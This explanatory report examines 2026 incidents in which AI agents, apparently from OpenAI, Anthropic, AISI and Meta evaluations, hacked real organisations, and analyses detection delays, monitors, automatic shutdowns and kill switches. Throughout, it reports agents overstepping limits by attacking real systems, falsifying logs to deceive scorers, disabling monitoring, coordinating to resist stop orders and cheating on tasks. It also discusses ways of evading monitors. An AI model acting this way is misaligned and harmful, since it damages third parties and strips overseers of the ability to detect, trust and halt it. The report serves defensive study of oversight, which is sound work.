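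Few of the agents behaved as though they wanted to survive. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own runs, because the results would be useful to others. One agent received permission for such an experiment on condition that it accepted "permadeath", and went ahead. Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, until a fellow agent argued that the information would "save hundreds". OpenAI's account describes no attempt to copy the weights of either model. The agents left ordinary software on Hugging Face's machines and controlled it remotely, while the models stayed on OpenAI's hardware. If OpenAI had known about the attack, it could have ended it by stopping its own runs.

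This makes the intrusion good evidence about noticing and stopping agents that act from known machines, but not about containing a system that expects a shutdown and prepares for one. Such a system might have used its administrator access to run copies elsewhere, or kept quiet after 13 July instead of setting off another alarm.

Some of the agents' actions would still cause trouble for responders, whatever the agents wanted. The agent that opened the message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The newer agent then gave out hundreds of assignments, so stopping only the first agent would not have ended the project. By 13 July some agents were signing their messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation, which would also make it harder for a responder to post a convincing order to stop.

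The responders also could not have relied on an agent to warn them. Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset from a hijacked account. But these objections rarely changed what the agents did. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

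### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that agents wanted to hide from people rather than from automated checks. This finding is important for judging how the same agents might behave in a worse case, but it is among the hardest to verify. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and about 1.2 million message board entries.

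The researchers could not read all the transcripts themselves in six days, so they used roughly $400,000 worth of access to GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, then checked samples by hand. The same model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule out that it had misled them, and they found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The transcripts were not perfectly reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them while experimenting with ways to deceive the scorer. Subtler changes might have escaped notice.

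OpenAI also set limits on the work. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI investigated the incident or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run the research model themselves. OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published, but they state that they noted every removal important to their conclusions. They accepted no payment.

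Within those limits, the evidence about what the agents did is strong. The researchers estimate that they saw a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board between 7 and 13 July, and much of their account agrees with what the two companies found separately. There is less evidence about the human response. Nobody outside OpenAI has published an examination of why staff let the run continue on 27 June or what they did in the five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July.

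## Whether responders can notice and act in time

Response time is the sum of four parts:

response time = detection + recognition + decision + execution

Responders have to stop an AI system before it can do irreversible harm. The time this takes runs from the system's first harmful action and has four stages. Detection ends when a person or a monitoring tool registers that something is wrong. During recognition, responders work out what the signal means. Someone with the authority then has to decide to stop the system, and execution lasts until it has stopped.

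Suppose an agent that books hospital appointments starts copying patient records to an outside server at noon, and would need four hours to copy them all. A monitoring tool raises an alert at 2 p.m. By 2:40 an analyst has traced the copying to the agent, at 3:00 her manager agrees to cut it off, and at 3:05 an engineer revokes its credentials. The agent has then been copying for 3 hours and 5 minutes, and a little under a quarter of the records are saved. Noticing the copying an hour earlier would have saved another quarter, while revoking the credentials in one minute instead of five would have saved less than 2% more.

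Carlucci and colleagues build this deadline into their definition of loss of control within an AI company. They say people have lost control when they can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They question whether a 30-minute delay in monitoring is short enough given how fast agents act. The attackers in the July intrusion would have taken about 160 actions in 30 minutes at the average rate Hugging Face recorded on the busiest day.

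### Acting fast and spreading fast

How soon a system can do irreversible harm depends on how much one copy does in a given time and how quickly the number of machines under its control grows. A faulty share-trading program might place thousands of orders a minute from a single computer, but the harm stops when somebody turns that computer off. A worm might infect only one new machine a day from each machine it already occupies, but after three weeks a single infection would have become about two million. OpenAI's agents acted quickly in July, but their models stayed on OpenAI's own hardware.

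If the number of infected machines doubles in a fixed time d, then after a time t the number is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

where N₀ is the number at the start. On 19 July, 5 hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert at OpenAI and the first attempt to stop the agents. If a worm had occupied 100 machines at the time of such an alert and doubled daily, it would have occupied 117 by the end of the delay, an increase of 17%. If it had doubled every hour, it would have occupied about 4,700.

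With a doubling time of a few seconds, the formula soon gives more machines than exist. Real growth levels off as a worm runs out of vulnerable machines, which in this case would happen within minutes, hours before anyone acted. Before growth levels off, acting one doubling time sooner halves the number of machines responders have to clean up. If a worm doubles daily, responders should work through the night, but spending ten minutes checking the evidence would let it grow by only about 0.5%.

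### The worm that outran everyone

The best measurements of very fast spread come from SQL Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software. It started spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Infections by Code Red, a worm from 2001, doubled about every 37 minutes.

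The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines. At its initial rate, it could have spread from one machine to that many in under two and a half minutes. Growth slowed because its copies clogged the network and often hit machines that were already infected, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

The Slammer worm had no destructive payload, but its traffic alone led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) also mentions that data-entry terminals failed at the 911 emergency service in Bellevue, Washington.

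Within an hour, many network operators had blocked the Slammer worm's traffic. This relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every machine it could. Operators could block the traffic only because it was distinctive and used a channel that few essential services needed. If Slammer had used the channel that carries ordinary web pages, blocking that channel might have done more harm than the worm.

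Responders could still restore connections, find the infected machines and install the patch that Microsoft had released months before. Anyone who had installed it in time was safe however fast the worm spread. The infected machines were relatively easy to find because they kept sending traffic. Moore and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated worm might have gone quiet after ten minutes. Identifying the attack could then have taken hours or days, and many of the infected machines might never have been found. They conclude that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic.

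It would be hard for an AI model to copy itself that quickly. Slammer was 376 bytes long, fitted into a single packet of data and did not wait for a reply. Code Red was slower mainly because it had to wait for each target to answer. An agent exploring an unfamiliar network also has to read each reply before choosing its next step. To copy itself, it must send its model weights too. If they take up 500 gigabytes, this takes about 11 hours at 100 megabits per second, or less than seven minutes over a connection 100 times faster, of the kind common in data centres. The receiving machine also needs enough computing power to run them.

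However, an agent could write a small worm and direct it from wherever the model was running. It might then take control of tens of thousands of machines in minutes while the model stayed in one place. Responders who found and stopped the model would still have to clean up the machines, but nothing would be left to plan the next attack. Running rare software would offer little protection against such a worm. Moore and colleagues estimate that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of only 20,000 machines in under an hour.

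### Intrusions that take an hour

Most intruders have to find their way through a network one step at a time, so they are much slower than Slammer. But AI can speed up these steps. Security Magazine describes an intrusion that, according to researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig, AI carried out from start to finish. The attacker broke in through a vulnerable programming tool and took credentials for the victim's cloud account. It used these to get a stored key, used the key to enter another server, and copied a database from there. The attack took less than an hour. The July intruders took almost 13 hours to extend their access across Hugging Face's clusters.

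Two cases are too few to establish an average, and security companies tend to publicise the most striking ones, but these cases show how fast a defender may have to act. If an attack can finish in 55 minutes, a company that checks its alerts only every four hours will usually miss the chance to stop it, however quickly it acts afterwards.

In July 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, brought together about 50 experts from government, industry and universities. Its *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that they broadly agreed AI had so far made only an incremental difference to attackers, who were earning plenty of money with established methods. Leading agents could then complete only half of software tasks about an hour long. The experts nonetheless cautioned that even short periods of autonomy might be enough to speed up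 attacks. The Sysdig case supports this, since an attack that takes less than an hour does not require an agent that can work reliably for days.

The same experts described defenders as overloaded. Analysts must sort through a huge number of alerts. AI could help, but companies have struggled to adopt such tools because of regulation, integration costs and the need to explain what the tools do. The experts also worried that AI developers took a long time to detect breaches and sometimes relied on outsiders to tell them. A year later, several developers and a government institute discovered that they had been slow to notice what their own agents were doing.

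### Days, weeks and months before anyone noticed

Of these organisations, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was probably the quickest. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models, deliberately leaving internet access on. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. The volunteer refused to approve the code.

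On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines, but detection had taken up to three days.

AISI accepts that it would have noticed sooner if it had monitored the evaluation as it ran. It relied on general security monitoring because it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. The agent set off the alert by using Tor to get around some network restrictions. Another agent might do as much harm without producing such unusual traffic.

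Anthropic took much longer to notice intrusions by its own model, Claude. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, with the earliest activity dating from April. Claude had been told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

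Two of the three incidents ended without anyone at Anthropic stepping in. In one, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time it had run on 15 real machines. In the other, a research model concluded that its target was real and stopped attacking it, but only after breaking in. In the third incident, an older model also realised that its target was real but carried on.

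Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. Staff then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. At one minute each, those 9.2 million transcripts would take a person about 77 years of full-time work to read, so investigators depend on AI to read this much evidence.

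On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic took more than two months to discover what had happened.

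A faster response could not have prevented the tip, because the action was complete as soon as Claude submitted the form. The spam filter kept the tip from wasting detectives' time. Two days after notifying the police, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of unintended action on real websites, including submitting sensitive forms and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and considered these actions much less serious than the break-ins.

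| Incident | First unsanctioned action to discovery | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests, July | Up to three days | AISI stopped all runs within an hour of the alert |
| Anthropic's tests, earliest activity in April | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations the same day |
| Anthropic's test, January | At least six months | Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts |
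| False police tip, 18 July | More than two months | Anthropic notified the police on 7 October |

Meta made a similar disclosure in August. *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that one of Meta's models reached the internet during a security test and exploited a weakness in another company's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, an outside company, and promised a report after its investigation. Irregular had also built the tests in which Claude broke into real systems, so if it had noticed the problem during one developer's tests, it could have warned the other.

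Somebody eventually found all of these incidents, so the longest delays may be missing. Better records would help. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, sometimes trying to hide what they had done. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but METR suggests narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

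### Signs to look for

The Institute for Security and Technology wants people to decide in advance what would count as a warning. Its paper *Something Mysterious Is Happening* sets out a framework based on a method that intelligence agencies use to track emerging threats. For example, an army that plans to invade will usually move fuel and field hospitals towards the border first, so analysts watch for those movements. The framework's seven indicators are patterns of AI behaviour that could signal a progression towards loss of control if they appear consistently.

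The Institute for Security and Technology says AI systems have already shown behaviours such as copying their weights to an outside server, deleting the model intended to succeed them, rewriting their own instructions to preserve their goals and getting around a shutdown mechanism. These would leave clear traces in a company's records. Other behaviours it lists are harder to see because someone has to compare how the model behaves in different settings. A model may act differently when it detects a test, hide its reasoning from the tools researchers use to inspect it, or pursue a goal that served it well in training but is wrong for a new situation. The slowest sign to appear is a gradual loss of alignment over repeated deployments, which might never trigger an alert.

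The framework also has five warning levels. Level 0 means that nobody has observed any of the indicators in research, testing or ordinary use, so it no longer applies if any have appeared, even in experiments. The higher levels therefore have to distinguish a minor laboratory finding from an emergency, or responders will learn little from them.

In the summer of 2026, the first alerts came from ordinary security signals that are not specific to AI. OpenAI's tools flagged network scanning on 27 June and unusual use of access rights on 19 July, and AISI's flagged the Tor traffic. A list of AI warning signs would probably help staff more with recognising an emergency than with detecting the first signs of one, because it would tell them which discoveries turn a routine alert into an emergency. One such discovery was the message board that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June. AISI later found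 that one of its agents had left public messages offering to work with others, and that subsequent agents had used the accounts it left behind. Any such list should therefore include unsanctioned cooperation between separate agents.

A longer list also produces more false alarms. Anthropic's first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts in a search that confirmed four serious incidents. That ratio is tolerable in a retrospective search, but a security team that received alerts at a similar ratio would soon stop reading them. A monitor used during an emergency has to be much more selective, even if it then misses some real cases. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one that Anthropic has since built for its test environments. This classifier watches for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It might not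 have caught the false police tip, because that agent was meant to be using the web.

### Where the time has gone

Detection has usually been by far the longest part of response time. If a system had spread while unnoticed, doubling only once a week, one copy would have become 4,096 in the 12 weeks Anthropic took to find its April incident. The hour AISI took to stop its agents would have increased the number by only 0.4%. Developers would therefore gain far more by noticing sooner than by shutting agents down faster, at least while the agents are still on machines the developers control.

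Recognition has sometimes been the greater problem. Hugging Face during the attack and OpenAI on 27 June both had alerts but did not understand them in time. Slow recognition may also explain part of OpenAI's delay on 19 July.

This evidence gives the pessimists some support. Most of these agents made little effort to hide from people, yet they went unnoticed for days or months. A system that tried to hide, as the pessimists expect a capable one to do, would presumably go unnoticed for longer. But the pessimists also strongly emphasise the speed of AI, which had little to do with these delays. Anthropic had records of what its agents had done but had not searched them. It could have discovered the April incident in May with the same tools. More frequent searches and live monitoring could remove much of this delay.

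The quick decisions by AISI and Anthropic to stop their tests are weaker evidence against the pessimists than they may appear, because stopping a test doesn't cut off any customers. A bank deciding whether to switch off the agents that process its payments would face a much harder choice, and might spend longer on it than on the rest of the response.

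## Whether the response can be left to machines

Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could stop a worm as fast as Slammer. The main reply to the argument from speed is that software should likewise detect and stop a dangerous AI system, and people should review the decision afterwards. AI companies already use software for much of the detection. Letting it also decide when to shut a system down is sensible only if it is right often enough, given the harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

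### OpenAI's rules since July

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion sets out new rules for its research systems. AI monitors check a model's actions, and the reasoning it writes out before acting, for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff can end the experiment. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the staff on call saw no need to stop the run, but under the new rule they would have been expected to pause it unless they could establish that the alarm was false.

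OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, and in its August account it described fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems as the end goal. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two Democratic members of the US House of Representatives about this work on 2 September but did not give them the logs from the July incident.

The monitoring is expensive. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, classifiers pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator, which can page staff. The process uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, so a company that spent $1 million a day running agents would spend another $200,000 monitoring them. OpenAI requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning,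 a kind of training by trial and error. For its more capable Astra models, OpenAI requires it for all work with tools.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that tracks the models running across the company's research machines and halts their output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop them. The two 30-minute periods allow up to an hour before that decision, so almost all the time OpenAI could still save is in noticing the problem and deciding whether to stop the models. Responses can also take longer than the targets. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an agent that reached the internet from a training sandbox.

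### An estimate made with hindsight

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been 10 July at the latest, and staff could have prevented the attack by following the pause rule.

This is weak evidence that the monitors would catch the next incident. They were not running on the tests in July, so OpenAI had to work out afterwards what they would have found. By then its researchers knew what to look for. For their review of past records, they had made the monitors better at finding the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitors should do well on the July records. OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. It also does not say how many harmless runs the monitors would have flagged in the same week, and staff who received too many alerts might have ignored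 the important one.

The July agents' written reasoning was also unusually easy to interpret. OpenAI found it highly explicit about the agents' attempts to deceive the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied were clearly interested in falsifying the record of their actions, but the agents did not seem interested in manipulating their reasoning. A system that expected people to read its reasoning might be less open.

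A simple rule might have done as well as the monitors. The agents first reached a public website on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face's systems leaked any data. Software that ended every run in a closed test as soon as an agent got online could have stopped them then, if it could detect the connection. This suggestion also benefits from hindsight, but writing such a rule did not require foreseeing message boards or stolen credentials, because the sandbox was meant to keep agents off the internet.

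### How Hugging Face used AI

Hugging Face had to rely on its AI tools during a real attack. According to its disclosure, a language model sorts its security data to separate real signals from everyday noise, and the company discovered the intrusion when this system linked several signals, though too late to prevent the breach. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying that defenders had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems while the attackers kept trying new routes, and that the successful route was hard to pick out among thousands of failures.

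AI made a clearer difference to the investigation. Hugging Face used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstruct their order, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. At one minute per event, a person would have needed about seven weeks of full-time work.

AI made the investigation more thorough as well as faster. The attackers had encoded much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the stolen secrets. The investigators found the rest after using AI to help decode the traffic. If they had replaced only the passwords and keys found in the first search, the attackers could have kept using the others.

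### Safety filters that blocked the responders

Hugging Face first tried to do this analysis with leading commercial models. It had to send them large numbers of real attack commands and pieces of malicious code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. PromptArmor's *How OpenAI hacked Hugging Face* quotes Hugging Face as saying that Claude Opus and Fable refused a large part of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It ran the model on its own machines, which also kept the attackers' data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

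David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, concluded that American companies should drop such limits. According to Fortune, he wrote that there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily, and that the safeguards had "impaired defensive security". Hugging Face, however, says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. A model that analysed attack code for anyone who asked would also help attackers.

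Diana Kelley, the head of security at Noma Security, suggests a narrower solution, which is to give legitimate responders a verified way past the filters. Kelley objects in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* that no leading provider offers one. Providers would have to check who qualifies before an emergency, since a hospital that has just found an intruder cannot wait several days for approval. They would also have to protect the approved accounts, which criminals would want to steal.

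Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a capable model that they can run themselves. Many small organisations do not have the computers or staff for this, but a national CERT could keep such a model ready for them. A backup is more necessary if the response is automatic. Software that depended on a commercial model would have stalled when the model refused, perhaps at night with nobody available to replace it.

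### What trading halts show

Financial exchanges have let machines interrupt other machines for years. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell to about 9% below the previous day's close, much of it within minutes. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers automatically paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, which was too short for any official to have considered the matter and acted. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and then began to recover.

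Some individual shares continued to fall after the pause, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Regulators responded by adding automatic pauses for individual shares. They also revised the rule for the whole market, so that a 7% fall in the S&P 500 index now normally stops US share trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020.

A fixed rule works well here because everyone can see the price and an unnecessary pause does little harm. People can use the 15 minutes to find out what is happening before trading continues. Pausing an AI test is similar, because the company loses some computing time but can usually restart the test later. A long pause in training is more disruptive. OpenAI says its safety work after July significantly delayed its research, but it can still resume training.

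Stopping an agent that people depend on may cause harm that restarting it cannot undo. Someone can switch an ambulance dispatch agent back on after ten minutes, but that does not help a patient who needed an ambulance in the meantime. An agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one, so that doctors cannot rely on either. Stopping a security agent could let in a different intruder. In such cases, an automatic stop is safe only if a simpler program or trained staff can take over immediately.

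### False alarms

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when dangerous behaviour is rare. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day, and ten of these are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless tasks will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% will be genuine.

Whether software should act on such alarms depends on the stakes. If p is the chance that an alarm is genuine, L is the loss that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping, then stopping is worthwhile on average when

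p × L > C

Suppose each dangerous task would cause $1 million of damage. If pausing a task costs $1,000, pausing is worthwhile when more than one alarm in 1,000 is genuine, so the software should act on all 1,009 alarms. If the agents run hospital equipment and each pause costs $100,000, at least one alarm in ten has to be genuine. Acting on all 1,009 would then cost about $101 million to prevent $9 million of damage.

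If a second check keeps eight of the nine genuine alarms and only one in 100 of the false ones, about 18 alarms remain and 44% of them are genuine. Automatic stops would then be worthwhile even in the hospital. OpenAI's automated investigator serves a similar purpose. OpenAI is also adding traps. A trap can be as simple as a fake password that no legitimate task requires. An agent would rarely have an innocent reason to use one, so software could stop the agent immediately.

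Blocking a single action is also less disruptive than stopping the agent. In an optional mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews actions that need special permission and either blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. In preliminary experiments with records from July, this system would have flagged most of the agents' dangerous actions. But OpenAI warns that checking individual actions is not enough when agents work for hours or days, because a series of steps can be dangerous even if each step looks harmless. Software could therefore block doubtful actions and stop sequences that cross a clear line, but refer other suspicious sequences to a person.

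### Shutdowns that an attacker wants

An attacker could also trigger a shutdown on purpose. When a website locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows the username can lock out its owner with five wrong guesses. Similarly, criminals who learned what would halt a bank's payment agents could stop its payments and demand money to stop interfering. They could also cause so many false alarms that the bank turned off its automatic stops, and then begin the real attack.

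An automatic rule can cause trouble that nobody intended. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. As prices approached these limits, investors had a reason to sell before trading stopped. The market closed early on two of the rule's first four days, and the authorities then suspended the rule.

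Engineers can reduce these risks by stopping only the agent that set off the alarm and letting a person restart it quickly after a check. This gives an attacker less to gain from a false alarm, but it may not be enough against many agents working together, as in July.

Control Room involves a similar compromise. OpenAI built it to stop the models' output if Control Room itself fails, so that a rogue agent could not keep running simply by crashing it. *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* (Moon, 2026) reports that agents had switched off a system that was watching them, so the danger of interference is real. But the design also lets anyone who can crash Control Room interrupt OpenAI's research. That risk is reasonable for a research laboratory, but an ambulance service could not accept it.

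### Monitors with the same weaknesses

Adding monitors helps only if they miss different attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight of them every time, caught 12 some of the time, and never caught the other 20. If each run had an independent 50% chance of catching a given attack, the chance that all ten runs would miss it would be about one in 1,000. Bad luck therefore doesn't explain the 20 misses, and another ten runs of the same monitor would probably not have caught many of them.

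A monitor built on the same model as the agent it watches may share the agent's blind spots. For instance, if training has taught both to accept a shortcut, the monitor may not report it. The same kinds of manipulation may also work on both. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

OpenAI answers this objection by calling for several overlapping, independent controls and assuming that models will attack the controls themselves. For example, a company could combine an AI monitor with a fixed limit on network traffic and a trap password. An agent might persuade the monitor that its actions were harmless, but the traffic limit would still apply. The company should also run these controls on separate machines with separate credentials. On 19 July, agents at OpenAI gained access to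 tokens for the services that store OpenAI's secrets and manage access to its systems, so controls that shared credentials could have failed together.

Using a model from another developer would give further protection, though models trained on much of the same text may still make similar mistakes. Hugging Face did this without planning to when it switched to GLM-5.2. Wijk and colleagues, by contrast, had too much evidence to read by hand and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. OpenAI gave them free credits for this work, so they depended on the company for the model as well as the records.

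Wijk and colleagues also found that their AI classifier was especially unreliable at distinguishing direct attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs, so they combined the two categories in one analysis.

Investigators can expose false accusations and misread evidence by checking a sample of the model's findings by hand. To find what the model missed or left out, they also need to read a random sample of the records in which it found nothing wrong. They could also give the same records to another company's model and concentrate on the cases where the two models disagree.

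## Whether a system can be shut down on known machines

An order to stop an AI system, whether it comes from a person or from software, has to be carried out on the machines running the system. Responders know which machines to switch off when the system runs on its developer's machines or on others whose owners they can reach. But they may not know what else the system has started, changed or copied, so a full shutdown involves more than ending the program.

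### The steps of a shutdown

Suppose a supermarket chain uses AI agents to order stock and discovers that they have been renting extra servers in its name to run more agents. A full shutdown would have six steps:

1. End the processes. Engineers stop inference, the computation that produces a model's output, so the agents cannot plan anything further. Data centres often restart failed programs automatically, so the engineers have to turn that off too. They also have to find programs the agents wrote earlier, such as one that places an order every hour, because these run without the model.
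2. Revoke credentials. The chain cancels the passwords and keys it gave the agents, and any others they found or created. It also ends open sessions, because a program that has already logged in can often keep working after the password changes.
3. Cut the network. With traffic blocked in both directions, an agent on one machine cannot direct programs on another. Engineers leave the power on at first if investigators need what is in the machines' memory.
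4. Secure the model weights. The developer checks whether anyone has copied them and locks them away. It doesn't delete them, because investigators may need to run the model again.
5. Rebuild what the agents altered. Engineers reinstall the affected machines from copies that predate the first unauthorised action, since yesterday's backup may include yesterday's changes.
6. Check for ways back. On 19 July OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with a key that earlier agents had left in storage.

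The first three steps contain the system and work best if responders take them within the same few minutes. If they cancel credentials one at a time over an afternoon, an agent that is still running can use the remaining credentials to create new ones. The last two steps can take weeks.

Companies can already buy tools that halt AI agents. Axios describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, which lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company's account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. Salesforce says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But the product can presumably block only the credentials it manages, not those for an account the agent has opened elsewhere.

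The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would make some of these abilities compulsory. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the system's inference, end or suspend users' access and shut it down. After an emergency order, they would also have to preserve its weights and records of its activity. Officials would also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its abilities or moving the work that depends on it to an earlier version, so the supermarket could keep its shelves full while engineers investigated. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill in its current lame-duck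 session.

Stopping inference would have ended the attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not mention the credentials a system holds at other organisations, or a search for ways it could get back in, so the system could return even if a company complied with the bill.

### What METR found inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering 16 February to 16 March, contains the most direct evidence on whether a rogue system inside an AI company could survive an attempt to shut it down. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read their internal models' raw written reasoning and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harmful actions agents could take), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

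According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. David Rein, who carried out METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring, wrote 16 effective and 16 ineffective strategies for subverting it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) says that Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling which were effective. A system that cannot tell good plans from bad ones is unlikely to devise a good one and follow it for weeks.

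The motive was usually to finish a task or to appear to have finished it. When METR made one programming task hard enough, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. In another case, the same model was told to use a particular AI service, found that the account had no credit left, and searched online for someone offering a free model instead. Agents that run short of computing power therefore have a reason to take more, which is all a small rogue deployment requires. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

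The companies' monitors caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but their quality varied. Rein, playing a hostile model, got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. However, METR thinks the monitors would have caught Rein almost immediately if they had also read Rein's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Rein estimated that a rogue Claude would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks, because it would have to take many actions to achieve anything.

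Companies also varied in how they protected model weights. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic and OpenAI required two people to approve access to the weights, that Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and that Meta had no publicly known rule of this kind. The rule matters for shutdown because a system that cannot copy its weights has to keep running on machines the company owns.

METR thought only small rogue deployments were plausible. At Anthropic, the gap that Rein found would have allowed roughly one copy of a frontier model to run unmonitored. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or made one that could withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. So in early 2026, a company that knew it had a rogue deployment and treated it as urgent could probably have shut it down. But it is hard to know that a rogue deployment exists.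 OpenAI shut down its research model in July, but its agents had been misusing the package server since May.

Any participating company could withdraw without explanation until it had approved the release of its private information, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR let participants remove private details and contested few of the removals. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships. METR nonetheless stands by its conclusions, and it did not need the companies' approval for the report as a whole.

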